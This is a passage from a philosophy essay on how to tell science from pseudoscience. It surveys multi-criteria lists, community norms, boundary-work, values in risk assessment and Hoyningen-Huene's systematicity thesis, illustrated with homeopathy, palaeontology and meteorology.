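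Laudan also underestimated the word "pseudoscience" when he called it a hollow phrase that does "only emotive work". The word can describe a doctrine whose promoters claim support that it lacks. It has also always been an insult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to 1796, when the historian James Pettit Andrew called alchemy a "fantastical pseudo-science". But a term of condemnation can still have a definite meaning, as "perjury" does. Laudan seems to have needed some such word himself, since he wrote of "quackery" in the same paragraph.

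The word "pseudoscience" is most useful to people who cannot examine every claim separately. Suppose a school board receives a new creationist textbook every year, each with different arguments about fossils or rocks. If the board knows that the movement behind the books has repeatedly ignored or evaded the evidence against earlier ones, it has a reason to distrust the next one before a geologist assesses it. If a geologist then finds that one of the new arguments is sound, the board should accept that argument, even if it calls the movement pseudoscience.

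## Can several criteria succeed where one failed?

A school board that distrusts a movement because of its record usually relies on several signs. The movement's members may do no research of their own, quote only favourable results and never mention that a rival theory explains more. Honest scientists sometimes do these things too, so no single sign is proof, but together they are good grounds for suspicion. Since the 1980s many philosophers have tried to turn this kind of judgement into a demarcation criterion by replacing the single test with a list.

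Wittgenstein's account of games gave some philosophers a model for using several criteria. Most games have a winner, but a child throwing a ball against a wall and catching it is playing a game nobody wins. Skill matters in chess but not in snakes and ladders. Games still resemble one another, as relatives do when some share a nose and others a way of walking. Philosophers call "game" a family-resemblance concept, meaning that its instances have overlapping features but need not all share any one of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on pseudoscience, the British philosopher John Dupré proposed in 1993 that science is also a family-resemblance concept. The sciences do differ in their features. For example, physicists state their laws in mathematics, while anatomists hardly state laws at all.

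Some arithmetic shows how much variety this allows. Suppose we list ten features of science and count a field as scientific if it has at least seven of them. Writing C(10,7) for the number of ways to choose seven things from ten, the number of ways to pass is

C(10,7) + C(10,8) + C(10,9) + C(10,10) = 120 + 45 + 10 + 1 = 176.

If a science needed all ten features, there would be only one way to qualify. If it needs only seven, any two sciences share at least four features, because each lacks at most three, and any three sciences share at least one. But four sciences may have no feature that all of them share, because their missing features, up to three each, can cover all ten.

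Laudan suspected that the sciences have no epistemic feature in common. Even if he was right, they could all pass a test like this one, because it doesn't require every feature on the list. The test also meets his demand for strict conditions, since having at least seven of the features would be both necessary and sufficient for being a science.

### Lists for whole fields

Mario Bunge, an Argentine philosopher who trained as a physicist, drew up one of the most detailed lists of criteria. In *What Is Pseudoscience?* (1984), he compared judging a field to testing whether a piece of metal is gold, which takes more than checking its colour and shine. He described any field of knowledge, genuine or fake, by ten components: the community of people who work in it, the society around them, what they study, their general outlook, the logic and mathematics they use, what they borrow from other fields,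 their problems, their accumulated knowledge, their aims and their methods.

Bunge then set twelve conditions for a science. Most concern a single component of the field. For example, the people must have specialised training and exchange information, and others must be able to check and criticise their methods. Two concern the field as a whole. Its components must change as a result of research, and it must overlap with at least one neighbouring research field.

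Bunge classed a field as non-scientific if it fails any of the twelve conditions, and as pseudoscientific if people also advertise it as science, so his is not yet a family-resemblance account. The test is very strict, since one condition requires a realist theory of knowledge, on which science describes a world that exists independently of us. Ernst Mach, who thought scientific laws were economical summaries of experience, did not hold such a theory. A physics community that agreed with him would fail the condition however good its experiments were.

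Bunge's main example was parapsychology. Parapsychologists run experiments, so a single criterion such as "uses experiments" might admit their field as a science. Bunge objected that their controls were poor, that they kept retesting the same conjectures without a conclusive result, and that they had found no laws. He added that moving objects by thought would violate the conservation of energy. Conflict with established science counts against parapsychology under three of his headings: its general outlook, its borrowings from other fields, and its place in the system of knowledge. Counting the same fault three times makes no difference if one failure is enough to exclude a field, but it could decide the result if a field needs seven points out of ten.

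The German philosopher Martin Mahner adopted Bunge's idea of judging whole fields, including their people, methods and aims, but combined it with family resemblance, so that a science need not meet every criterion. Judging whole fields avoids some problems of judging statements alone, since a creationist movement does not become a science by printing a correct sentence about DNA. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mahner listed twenty criteria and thought there could be as many as fifty.

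Paul Thagard, who had once tried to define pseudoscience by lack of progress and neglect of rival theories, proposed a shorter list in his book *Computational Philosophy of Science* (1988). It pairs typical features of science with typical features of pseudoscience:

- Scientists look for correlations, whereas pseudoscientists reason from resemblances, as when astrologers connect Mars with war because the planet is red like blood.
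- Scientists look for evidence both for and against their theories, whereas pseudoscientists neglect evidence.
- Scientists compare their theories with alternatives, whereas pseudoscientists ignore the alternatives.
- Scientists use simple theories that explain many kinds of fact, whereas pseudoscientists need many ad hoc hypotheses.
- Scientists develop new theories that explain new facts, whereas pseudoscientists keep much the same doctrine.

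*Pluralism and the Problems of Demarcation* presents the objection that most of Thagard's criteria are individually unnecessary for science and that together they are insufficient. This would defeat a strict definition, but it does less damage to Thagard's criteria because he offered them as typical features. We then need to know how closely a field must match them to count as science.

Pigliucci reduced the list to two features that can vary by degree, empirical support and theoretical understanding, and made them the axes of a graph. Theoretical understanding includes a theory's internal coherence. Particle physics and evolutionary biology score high on both. Many social sciences have plenty of data but incomplete theories. Superstring physics, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings, has sophisticated mathematics but had not been connected to any new evidence when Pigliucci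 wrote in 2013. He placed the search for extraterrestrial intelligence in a middle region of proto-science, and astrology and the denial that HIV causes AIDS in the corner where both scores are low.

The graph clearly shows why string theory and astrology differ, although neither has empirical support. But a low score for support does not distinguish a refuted theory from an untested one. Astrology has failed many tests, whereas researchers have not been able to test string theory properly.

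Pigliucci suggested making the graph exact with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that string theory scores 0.9 for theory and 0.1 for evidence, and that astrology scores 0.1 for both. A common rule in fuzzy logic gives "it has good theory and good evidence" the lower of the two values, so both fields get 0.1. If we average the scores instead, string theory gets 0.5 and astrology still gets 0.1. Fuzzy logic doesn't determine which rule to use, and Pigliucci conceded that any way of measuring the scores would be controversial.

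### Homeopathy and palaeontology on one list

Homeopathy is a good test for such lists because almost all scientists regard it as pseudoscience, yet its practitioners have journals, colleges and clinical trials. The German doctor Samuel Hahnemann founded it in the 1790s on the idea that a substance which causes symptoms in healthy people cures similar symptoms in the sick. Homeopaths repeatedly dilute and shake the substance, and believe this makes it stronger.

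Palaeontology, the study of fossils, is a useful comparison because it is clearly a science but doesn't look much like laboratory physics. The table applies a list of seven faults to both fields. Hansson published the list in 1983, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reproduces it.

| Fault | Homeopathy | Palaeontology |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in authority | Partly: many practitioners still defer to Hahnemann's rules | No: specialists' opinions carry weight, but others can examine the same fossils |
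| Unrepeatable experiments | Yes: laboratory effects of extreme dilutions have not held up when others checked them | No, although nobody can rerun an extinction |
| Handpicked examples | Yes: practitioners cite patients who recovered | Partly: few animals fossilise, so the examples are unrepresentative |
| Unwillingness to test | Partly: homeopaths run trials but rarely put their basic principles at risk | No |
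| Disregard of refuting information | Yes: many cite small favourable trials and ignore better ones | Seldom |
| Built-in subterfuge, so that a test can only confirm | Yes: both improvement and worsening can count as signs that a remedy works | Partly: "the fossil record is incomplete" can excuse a missing fossil |
| Explanations given up without replacement | Yes | No |

Homeopathy comes out much worse, as it should, but filling in the table takes judgement at almost every step. Bunge wrote in 1984 that he had never heard of a homeopathic laboratory, which would suggest unwillingness to test. Four years later the French immunologist Jacques Benveniste reported in *Nature* that a solution of antibodies still affected blood cells after he had diluted it until no antibodies should remain. The effect disappeared when investigators repeated the experiment in his laboratory without letting the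 experimenters know which tubes were which. Homeopaths have also run many clinical trials, so whether they count as willing to test depends on whether willingness includes accepting the results, which most of them have not done. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council reviewed the evidence in 2015 and found no illness for which there was reliable evidence that homeopathy works.

Palaeontologists also seem to have a built-in excuse when an expected intermediate form is missing. They can say that it did not fossilise or that nobody has found it yet, just as a homeopath whose patient does not improve can say that he has not yet found the right remedy. Someone who knew only that both groups make excuses would mark them alike, but palaeontologists can test theirs independently. Neil Shubin and his colleagues wanted to find an animal intermediate between fish and four-legged land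 animals, so they searched rocks of about the right age, some 375 million years old, in the Canadian Arctic. In 2004 they found *Tiktaalik*, a fish with a flexible neck and wrist-like bones in its fins.

Outsiders also find it hard to judge whether scientists are disregarding refuting information. After Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues proposed in 1980 that an asteroid had caused the extinction of the dinosaurs, many palaeontologists resisted the idea for years. They may have been ignoring good evidence or rightly waiting for more. To decide which, we would have to know what the fossils and rocks showed at the time.

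The last fault on the list depends on whether homeopaths offer anything in place of the chemistry they reject. Fasce (2017), in *What do we mean when we speak of pseudoscience?*, argues that the problem with homeopathy is that it violates the principles of chemistry without offering a better theory. The violation would not be a problem by itself, he argues, since new scientific theories sometimes contradict old ones. This is a good reason for the "yes" in the table, but it requires judging the theory itself, which takes some knowledge of chemistry.

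### Which criteria, and how many?

Hansson's list is one of many. Fasce compared 21 lists published between 1964 and 2016 and found 70 criteria. No criterion appeared in a majority of the lists. The three most common were lack of progress, deficient methods and conflict with the rest of science, which each appeared in nine. More than 60 per cent of the criteria appeared in only one or two lists. Some contradict each other, such as whether pseudoscientists make claims outside or within the domain of science.

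Fasce found no sign that later authors had learned from earlier ones. The seven newest lists agreed with one another no more than the seven oldest had. This counts against the idea that a better list will emerge if philosophers keep adding to it. The disagreement shows that authors have no shared method for choosing what to include, but it doesn't show that all the lists are wrong, since authors may pick out different symptoms of the same fault.

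Several popular criteria also fail when we apply them to real science. Requiring peer review, in which other specialists assess work before publication, would exclude unpublished private and military research. Treating conflict with accepted science as a fault would have counted against Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, which most geologists rejected for decades.

Fasce therefore kept only criteria that no science could fail. He proposed that something is pseudoscientific if people present it as scientific knowledge and it has at least one of three faults: it concerns things outside the domain of science, relies on deficient methods, or lacks evidence. This is much easier to use than a list of 70, but "deficient" has to mean *extremely* deficient. Otherwise, if Hansson's imaginary biochemist makes one experimental error and presents the badly supported result as science, her work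 would count as pseudoscience even though she defends no doctrine.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Demarcation without Dogmas* (Hirvonen and Karisto, 2022) proposes giving the criteria different weights, adding up the weights of those a field meets, and comparing the total with a threshold. The entry's objection is that nobody has a principled way to choose the weights.

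Suppose an established astrological society has trained members, has a journal and uses a lot of mathematics, but does not test its claims and has no reliable results. A small group in a new science tests its claims and gets reliable results, but has no training courses, no journal and little mathematics. If each of the five features counts for one point, the astrologers score three and the new science scores two. If testing and reliable results count for two points each, the astrologers still score three, but the new science scores four. The second set of weights is better, but we know this only because we already think that support for a claim matters more than having a journal.

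## Is science marked off by its community and its norms?

A journal is a sign of science only if its readers criticise what appears in it and its authors take the criticism seriously. Several philosophers and sociologists have therefore tried to distinguish science from its imitations by how a community treats claims. These proposals are sociological, and Popper objected to Kuhn's proposal for that reason.

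### Merton's four norms

In 1942 the American sociologist Robert Merton described four norms that he thought scientists share, which Bright and Heesen (2023) explain in *To be Scientific is to be Communist*. Universalism requires scientists to judge an idea without regard to who proposed it. Duhem broke this norm when he dismissed relativity as German. Communal ownership, which Merton called communism, requires scientists to make their work freely available and open to criticism instead of treating it as private property. Disinterestedness means judging by the evidence and not by personal benefit. Organised scepticism means testing claims systematically and treating none as beyond dispute.

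In a 2010 survey that Bright and Heesen cite, more than 75 per cent of scientists endorsed each of the four norms, and no more than about 25 per cent endorsed the opposite principles. This is good evidence of what scientists think they ought to do, but weaker evidence of what they do. A norm can still matter in a community whose members often break it, if breaking it has bad consequences for them. For example, if a chemist refuses to show her data, her colleagues will have less reason to trust her result.

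The members of such a community can be biased. *Pseudoscience as a Negative Outcome of Scientific Dialogue* explains this with the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory that people reason mainly to exchange arguments. When we defend our own views, we look for reasons in their favour and are easily satisfied. We examine other people's arguments more carefully, to avoid being misled. A group whose members have different biases can therefore find mistakes that each of them would miss alone. Lavoisier, for instance, had a reason to look for the water that Priestley overlooked in his hydrogen experiment.

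This works only if the members differ. Suppose each reader of a paper has an even chance of noticing a certain error. If five readers judge independently, all of them will miss it only about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵). If they all share the assumption that caused the error, five readers may be no more likely to catch it than one.

The American philosopher Helen Longino set out four conditions that a community must meet for its criticism to work well. It needs recognised places for criticism, such as journals and conferences. Its members must change their beliefs in response to that criticism. They must have public standards for judging theories and observations. Finally, they must regard every member as able to contribute, a condition Longino calls tempered equality, so that arguments rather than wealth or power decide what the group accepts.

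### Exclusion from a research tradition

Outsiders seldom have time to follow specialists' arguments, but they can often find out what the specialists concluded. In 2018 the philosopher Gregory Dawes proposed a criterion based on this, which *Pseudoscience as a Negative Outcome of Scientific Dialogue* quotes and develops. Under this criterion, one reason to call a theory scientific is that it belongs to a research tradition that a scientific community is actively pursuing. A reason to call it pseudoscientific is that its supporters present it as science even though such a community has refused to admit it or expelled it. Dawes does not regard exclusion as proof, since other reasons can outweigh it.

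Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, researchers took seriously the idea that the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine might help patients, and the idea was part of medical research while they were testing it. They soon found that the drug did not work, but some people went on promoting it as a treatment. Dawes's criterion gives even outsiders who have not read the trials a reason to call their claims pseudoscience.

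The specialists themselves cannot rely on the criterion this way. They have to judge a drug by its trials. If each rejected it only because the others had, their agreement would be no better evidence than one person's opinion.

Dawes's criterion also requires us to know which communities are scientific. If scientists are just the people who reject pseudoscience, the account is circular. Longino's conditions avoid this problem, because we can ask whether a group meets them without first asking which theories it accepts.

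They also help with judging groups that imitate science by holding conferences and publishing journals, which the historian Naomi Oreskes calls "facsimile science", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The Creation Research Society, founded in the United States in 1963, publishes a journal and reserves voting membership for people with a postgraduate degree in science. But members must also accept a statement that everything the Bible asserts is historically and scientifically true. Members have a place for criticism, but anyone can see from the statement, without knowing any geology, that they have agreed in advance not to let it change their minds on the main question.

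Other imitators are harder to recognise. WHYY's *The shadows of science* reports the historian Michael Gordin's warning that pseudoscientists will copy whatever trait scientists emphasise. If peer review is important, they will start their own peer-reviewed journals. The journal *Homeopathy* had reviewers and a major scientific publisher, but it lost its place in a leading citation ranking because about 71 per cent of the citations it received came from its own articles. Attention from other researchers is harder to fake than a journal, and the self-citation suggests that *Homeopathy* received little of it, although a small, sound specialty might also cite itself a lot.

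Scientific communities sometimes exclude good ideas too, as geologists did with continental drift until evidence from the sea floor changed their minds in the 1960s. In 1930, Dawes's criterion would have given an outsider a reason to distrust Wegener's theory. Her distrust would have been mistaken but reasonable, since the forces Wegener proposed were far too weak to move continents. Geologists had debated the theory in their journals, and a few, such as Arthur Holmes in Britain, kept working on it. Specialists can examine an idea fairly and still be wrong, but exclusion is a better reason for distrust when they have examined the idea than when they have refused to look at it.

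### Claims that are open to everyone

Bright and Heesen base their criterion on only one of Merton's norms, communal ownership. They propose that a claim is scientific to the degree that other researchers can obtain it, use it and evaluate it without property rights getting in the way. Their main target is commercial research. Resnik and Elliott (2023), in *Science, Values, and the New Demarcation Problem*, give the example of a drug company that runs ten trials comparing its product with others and publishes only the five that favour it. Each published trial may be faultless, but a doctor who reads all five will think too well of the drug, and she would need the other five to correct her opinion.

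The criterion excludes alchemists who kept their methods secret. It also counts against cranks, who share their work eagerly but reject anyone else's right to judge it. It admits failed experiments and refuted theories, which a criterion based on success would exclude. It also admits history and literary studies, which the German word *Wissenschaft* covers too.

Sound research fails Bright and Heesen's criterion, however, if it is secret. In the early 1900s William Gosset, who worked for the Guinness brewery in Dublin, found a way to draw reliable conclusions from small samples. Guinness restricted what its employees could publish, and Gosset's paper appeared in 1908 under the name "Student". By this criterion his result became much more scientific that year, although the argument for it had not changed. A careless safety study meets the criterion if its author publishes it and discusses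 it with critics, while a careful one that a company keeps secret does not.

Bright and Heesen accept this because they are classifying contributions to a shared project, and they deny that a contribution must be good to count. But for single claims, their criterion does not meet Laudan's demand for a difference in epistemic warrant. An engineer deciding whether to rely on a study needs to know how carefully it was done, and a public study may have been done carelessly. Openness supports a claim indirectly, because we have more reason to trust a result if many critics could have attacked it and none has succeeded. People outside a company lack that reason when its research is secret.

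Openness is less useful for excluding an astrologer who publishes all her charts and politely answers her critics. Bright and Heesen recommend it to stop companies from borrowing the reputation of science for research that nobody else can check, and do not present it as the only correct criterion.

### How scientists draw the line

If a scientific community decides what counts as science, its members may be judging their own competitors. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, studied how scientists set science apart from its rivals when describing it to the public. He called this boundary-work and argued that scientists use it to gain authority, money and jobs, to deny these to others, and to protect research from political interference.

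Gieryn's first example is John Tyndall, a physicist who lectured at the Royal Institution in London and campaigned for more public support for science. He faced two obstacles. The churches had great influence over education, and many people thought engineers had built the railways and telegraphs without much help from scientists.

Tyndall stressed that science is useful and relies on observation when he distinguished it from religion. He encouraged a proposal to test prayer by asking the nation to pray for the patients of one hospital and comparing death rates before and after, though nobody carried it out. When he distinguished science from the work of engineers, he stressed that it looks for unseen causes behind the facts and said that it no more needs a practical use than Homer's *Iliad* does.

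Tyndall described science in whichever way suited the rival he was facing. Gieryn does not accuse him of dishonesty, since science is both empirical and theoretical, and people value it both for its uses and for its own sake. But philosophers should still be careful about defining science by what scientists say when they are seeking support.

In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists used boundary-work against phrenologists, who claimed to read character from the bumps on a person's skull. George Combe, the leading phrenologist there, told his audiences to observe nature for themselves, but his critics replied that only trained people could judge. Combe also held that the cerebellum, a part of the brain, controls sexual activity and is larger in men than in women. When the philosopher William Hamilton found that it was larger in women, Combe answered that phrenology was an "estimative"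 science, not an exact one. Combe failed to get a chair at Edinburgh University, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science did not let him form a phrenological section. Yet physiologists later adopted some ideas from Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, and his principle that different parts of the brain have different functions survives in a modified form.

In *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, Gieryn later examined more disputes of this kind, including one about cold fusion, and found no stable criteria that absolutely separate science from non-science. Even if scientists draw the line wherever it benefits them, we can still ask where it should be, because people can have selfish motives for saying something true. A locksmith profits from telling us that our lock is broken, but we can check by trying the door. Similarly, the anatomists had positions to protect,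 but Combe's reply to Hamilton was poor whatever their motives were.

Boundary-work does weaken Dawes's criterion. If the people who exclude a theory gain from excluding it, their decision gives an outsider less reason to distrust the theory. She can then look for specialists with different interests. Neuroscientists today have no jobs to defend against phrenologists, and one who proved that skull bumps reveal character would become famous, but they still reject phrenology.

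### How much evidence of harm is enough?

Interests and values also affect the research itself. During the twentieth century most philosophers of science accepted what is now called the value-free ideal, which holds that moral, political and commercial values may influence which questions scientists study but should not influence which answers they accept. Elliott reports in *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal* that the dominant view among philosophers of science is now that we should reject this ideal. But few of them would accept a tobacco company's profits as a reason to conclude that smoking is harmless, so they need to separate legitimate influences from illegitimate ones. Bennett Holman and Torsten Wilholt named this problem in *The new demarcation problem* (2022). The problem mostly concerns the difference between good and bad science, since a study distorted by commercial interests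 may still be science.

In 1953 the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgements when they accept a hypothesis. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. A claim that a drug is safe should require more evidence than a claim about what Jupiter's atmosphere contains.

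A simple calculation shows how this works for a toxic chemical. Let *p* be the probability that the chemical is harmful, *C* the cost of restricting it if it is harmless, and *H* the cost of allowing it if it is harmful. The expected cost of restricting it is (1 − *p*)*C*, and the expected cost of allowing it is *pH*. A regulator who wants the lower expected cost should therefore restrict it when

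*p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, she should restrict the chemical when it is more likely than not to be harmful. If allowing a harmful chemical is nine times as bad, she should restrict it when the probability of harm is above 10 per cent. Toxicologists can estimate that probability, but she cannot learn from their experiments how to weigh illness against the loss of a useful product.

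Another American philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, since they can report the probability and leave the decision to the regulator. This is good advice when scientists can follow it, but toxicologists face similar choices before they have a probability to report. When a slide of rat tissue is ambiguous, for instance, someone must decide whether to record a tumour. The philosopher Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to such decisions about data.

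Douglas proposed that values may help decide how much evidence is enough, but must never count as evidence themselves. In the calculation, they may affect *C* and *H* but not *p*. For example, a regulator must not conclude that a chemical is probably harmful because she dislikes the company that makes it.

Resnik and Elliott object that this rule still leaves room for abuse, because companies can design studies to suit their interests. Suppose a chemical causes a certain tumour in 5 per cent of exposed rats, and the tumour never occurs in unexposed rats. A study of 100 exposed rats would almost certainly find at least one tumour, but a study of 10 would find none about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). A company that hoped to find nothing could choose the smaller study. It would then be using profit to decide what evidence other people have, without treating profit itself as evidence.

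Resnik and Elliott instead judge research by 18 norms, including honesty, rigour, openness, reproducibility and social responsibility. They rely on more detailed rules to apply these, such as requirements to register clinical trials and disclose financial interests. The norms apply whatever the researchers' values. A company that deliberately runs a study too small to detect harm violates rigour, and an environmental campaigner who hides a study that found no harm violates openness. This partly answers the charge that it is hypocritical to welcome concern for public health in research but not concern for profit.

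They apply the norms to bisphenol A, a chemical used in products such as the lining of food cans. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that it was safe at the levels people were exposed to. The agency relied largely on two studies that followed standard protocols and strict rules for record-keeping. Critics objected that the FDA had given little weight to academic studies, which had used newer methods to look for effects on hormones and had found evidence of possible harm. They also pointed to the other researchers' links with the chemical industry, while the FDA's defenders complained of poor quality control in academic laboratories. Some studies seemed to show harm at low doses but not at higher ones, which convinced many hormone specialists but few toxicologists. As in the dispute over Weber's detectors, the two sides disagreed about which experiments were competent.

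The FDA, other government bodies and academic scientists then ran a large joint study that combined the standard protocols with the newer methods, but the study did not settle the dispute. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut the daily intake it considers safe by a factor of 20,000, and Germany's risk-assessment institute disagreed with its reasoning.

Resnik and Elliott think the case supports their approach because it shows that people must weigh several norms and use judgement. The case shows that the problem is difficult, which is weak support for any particular way of dealing with it. Like the lists of criteria for science, their list of norms does not specify how much each item counts. Good record-keeping favoured the FDA's two studies, and sensitivity to hormonal effects favoured the academic ones. The norms are more useful for identifying clear abuses, such as hiding unfavourable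 trials.

Even research without such abuses can involve values that the public does not share. *No One Solution to the “New Demarcation Problem”* treats this as a separate problem from bias towards a preferred result, and says that solving it requires telling the public which values scientific advice reflects. If toxicologists recommend restricting a chemical once the probability of harm reaches 10 per cent, they should say that they consider missing a harm nine times as bad as a false alarm. Their expertise gives them more authority than other people to estimate the probability of harm, but not to decide how much worse it is to miss a harm than to raise a false alarm.

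## How does scientific knowledge differ from other reliable knowledge?

Toxicologists can estimate a chemical's dangers better than other people because they have better evidence. A mechanic also has better evidence than her customers about why a car won't start, yet few people would call her diagnosis science. Comparing science with pseudoscience does not explain why, because her diagnosis is sound. The table gives five examples of sound knowledge and an observation that would count against each.

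| Finding | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| A mechanic: the car won't start because its battery is flat | It still won't start with a charged battery |
| A detective: the suspect was in the house at nine | A camera recorded him in another town at nine |
| A tracker: a lame antelope passed here this morning | The trail leads to a healthy antelope |
| A historian: the Donation of Constantine is an eighth-century forgery | Someone finds a copy from the fifth century |
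| A mathematician: there is no largest prime number | No observation could |

The first four are falsifiable, even the historian's finding, which may look the least testable. In the Donation, the emperor Constantine, who died in 337, appears to give the pope authority over the western empire. The Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla tested the document's supposed date in 1440. He pointed out that it called Roman officials "satraps", a word that no Roman of Constantine's time would have used for them.

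Popper intended his criterion to separate mathematics, in the last row, from empirical science. But the criterion also groups the mechanic with the physicist. A claim about one car rules out much less than a law about all batteries, but that difference does not exclude the mechanic, because scientists also make claims about single events, such as the asteroid impact that the Alvarezes proposed. Falsifiability can help to distinguish empirical claims from other claims, but not science from other empirical inquiry.

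### More systematic than everyday knowledge

The German philosopher Paul Hoyningen-Huene made this comparison his main subject. Hoyningen-Huene (2007), in *Systematicity*, argued that scientific knowledge differs from other kinds, especially everyday knowledge, by being more systematic. He meant "science" in the broad sense that includes mathematics and history. He admitted that "systematic" is vague in the abstract, where it means little more than not random, unplanned or unordered, so he explained what it means in eight different respects. His book of the same title, *Systematicity* (2013), added critical discourse to make nine:

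- descriptions
- explanations
- predictions
- the defence of knowledge claims
- critical discourse, meaning organised criticism by other researchers
- epistemic connectedness, meaning explicit links to other knowledge
- an ideal of completeness
- the generation of new knowledge
- the representation of knowledge, as in graphs and the periodic table

A science need not be systematic in all nine respects. Bschir, Lohse and Chang note in *Introduction*, which opens a collection of papers on the book, that many legitimate sciences do not try to predict anything. Systematic description also means different things in mathematics and in art history. Hoyningen-Huene held that such meanings are connected by family resemblance, as Dupré had said of the sciences.

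Farmers, for example, knew a lot about the weather long before there were meteorologists. A farmer may describe a morning as bitterly cold. Mantzavinos (2016), in *The Nature of Science. A Dialogue*, repeats Hoyningen-Huene's comparison of such language with a household thermometer. Everyday speech has perhaps two or three dozen expressions for temperature, whereas the thermometer distinguishes about 500 values between −15 °C and 35 °C. Written readings also let people compare this March with one before they were born.

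A farmer may predict the weather from the saying that a red sky at night means a fine day tomorrow. Meteorologists can explain why this often works in Europe. The setting sun looks red when the air to the west is clear, and weather there usually comes from the west. They can also predict where the saying should fail, for example in the tropics, where the prevailing winds blow from the east. They make their own forecasts by putting measurements from around the world into computer models, which simplify the atmosphere enough to make the calculation possible.

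The difference is greatest in how the two defend their claims. The farmer remembers some of his successes and forgets some of his failures. Meteorologists record every forecast and score it, often with a formula that the American meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950:

score = average of (*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability of rain, and *o* is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days. Someone who knows only this, and forecasts a 30 per cent chance every day, scores 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. A farmer who always says definitely "rain" or "dry" and is right on eight days out of ten scores 0.20. His record sounds impressive, but by this measure it is hardly better than knowing how often it rains. Without a systematic check, neither he nor his neighbours would find this out.

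Hoyningen-Huene compared only knowledge of the same subject, so he could concede that police work on a suspected serial crime can be much more systematic than a loosely organised science without contradicting his thesis. A harder case for him is last month's politics, which a good newspaper and a journal of contemporary history may describe in much the same way. He thought the historian's article would still have more explicit connections to other knowledge, mostly in its footnotes. That is a small difference, and a reporter may have checked her facts just as carefully. His thesis fits weather lore and meteorology better than it fits good journalism and history.

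### Systematic but unsupported

Mantzavinos wrote his paper as a conversation between Hoyningen-Huene and a sceptical student. When Hoyningen-Huene mentions the drive for completeness in the sciences, the student adds that stamp collectors have it too. The student also points out that theology has a long history and closely connected claims. These examples show that people can organize things very well without having good evidence about the world.

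Oreskes (2019), in *Systematicity is necessary but not sufficient*, applied this objection to demarcation. She argued that homeopathy, creationism and climate change denial are all highly systematic, although most scientists and philosophers do not accept them as science. Homeopaths, for instance, have large reference books that list remedies for thousands of symptoms. In 2012 the Cato Institute, an American think tank, published an "Addendum" under the same title as a US government report on climate change. She also cited a review article about mitochondria, the parts of cells that supply energy, which credited similarities between living things to "a mighty creator". The article passed a journal's peer review and appeared online, and the journal stopped its publication only because much of the text was plagiarised.

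In *Replies*, Hoyningen-Huene (2018) responded to Oreskes and five other critics. He had already addressed the problem of imitation in his 2007 paper, where he admitted that a pseudoscience may look like a science at any one time and proposed comparing how the two develop. Scientists keep making their field more systematic wherever they can, by measuring more accurately, extending their theories or excluding rival explanations. In a typical pseudoscience, he argued, people go on applying the same ideas to the same kinds of case. They seldom test their basic assumptions themselves, and they make most of their changes to defend against outside critics.

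This answer is similar to Lakatos's account of degenerating programmes. It works well for creationism but less well for astrology, because astrologers now use software that gives the planets' positions far more precisely than Kepler's tables did. Their descriptions have become more systematic, but their forecasts are no more reliable. Proponents of homeopathy also carry out some of the tests of it. In 2014, a team led by Robert Mathie of the British Homeopathic Association published a review of randomised trials that used standard medical methods.

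Hoyningen-Huene can still say that astrologers and creationists do badly at defending their claims, which is one of his nine dimensions. One of Oreskes's reviewers had suggested a similar reply, that creationism is not systematic because its claims are untestable and it subordinates data to authority. Oreskes answered that if "systematic" covers every criticism, the argument becomes almost circular. She also said that Hoyningen-Huene's criteria do not mention testability. That is unfair, since his account of how scientists defend their claims includes testing theories against data. But her main objection stands. If poor testing is enough to exclude homeopathy, however well its practitioners classify symptoms, then testing matters more than the other dimensions, and Hoyningen-Huene's theory does not explain why.

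The thesis is therefore better as an account of how sciences grow out of sound everyday knowledge than as a test for pseudoscience. Hoyningen-Huene intended it mainly as the former.

### Other ways of finding out

Hansson also compares science with other sound knowledge, but he emphasises what they have in common. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he describes the sciences as fact-finding practices, which aim to find out, as far as possible, how things really are. Other examples are journalism, criminal investigation and a mechanic's search for a fault. Indigenous societies have such practices too, including animal tracking and traditional farming experiments. A farmer who plants a new variety of seed beside the old one to see which yields more is making a controlled comparison.

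On this view, telling science from pseudoscience is much like telling accurate journalism from inaccurate journalism, or a proper police investigation from a botched one. This helps correct the idea that only scientists have high standards of evidence. It also implies that a detective who frames a suspect resembles a pseudoscientist, although his subject is not scientific.

Hansson, whom Bárdos and Tuboly quote, defines science as the practice that gives us the most reliable statements currently possible about subjects that the "community of knowledge disciplines" covers. These subjects are nature, human beings, our societies, the things we build and the things we construct in thought, including mathematics. Where the disciplines' subject matter ends is largely a matter of convention. For example, the question of who, if anyone, killed the two young princes in the Tower of London was one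 for a criminal investigation in 1483 but is now one for historians.

The same skill can produce both scientific knowledge and other reliable knowledge, as animal tracking shows. A hunter reads an antelope's tracks to find food. In the 1990s the ecologist Philip Stander tested four Ju/'hoan trackers in Namibia on the tracks of animals whose identity and behaviour he could check, and they read nearly all of several hundred tracks correctly. He published the results with the trackers as co-authors and recommended their skill as a method for ecology. Their inferences became scientific data without any change in how they reasoned.

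Mahner, who adapted Bunge's list of criteria, thinks the most important distinction is between fields that produce reliable knowledge and fields that produce only the illusion of it, according to Bárdos and Tuboly. The natural sciences, mathematics, technology, the humanities, crafts and ordinary knowledge count as reliable, while astrology and magic do not, whether or not their followers claim to be scientific. This distinction is more useful for deciding whom to trust than the one between science and non-science, which puts carpenters and fortune-tellers in the same group.

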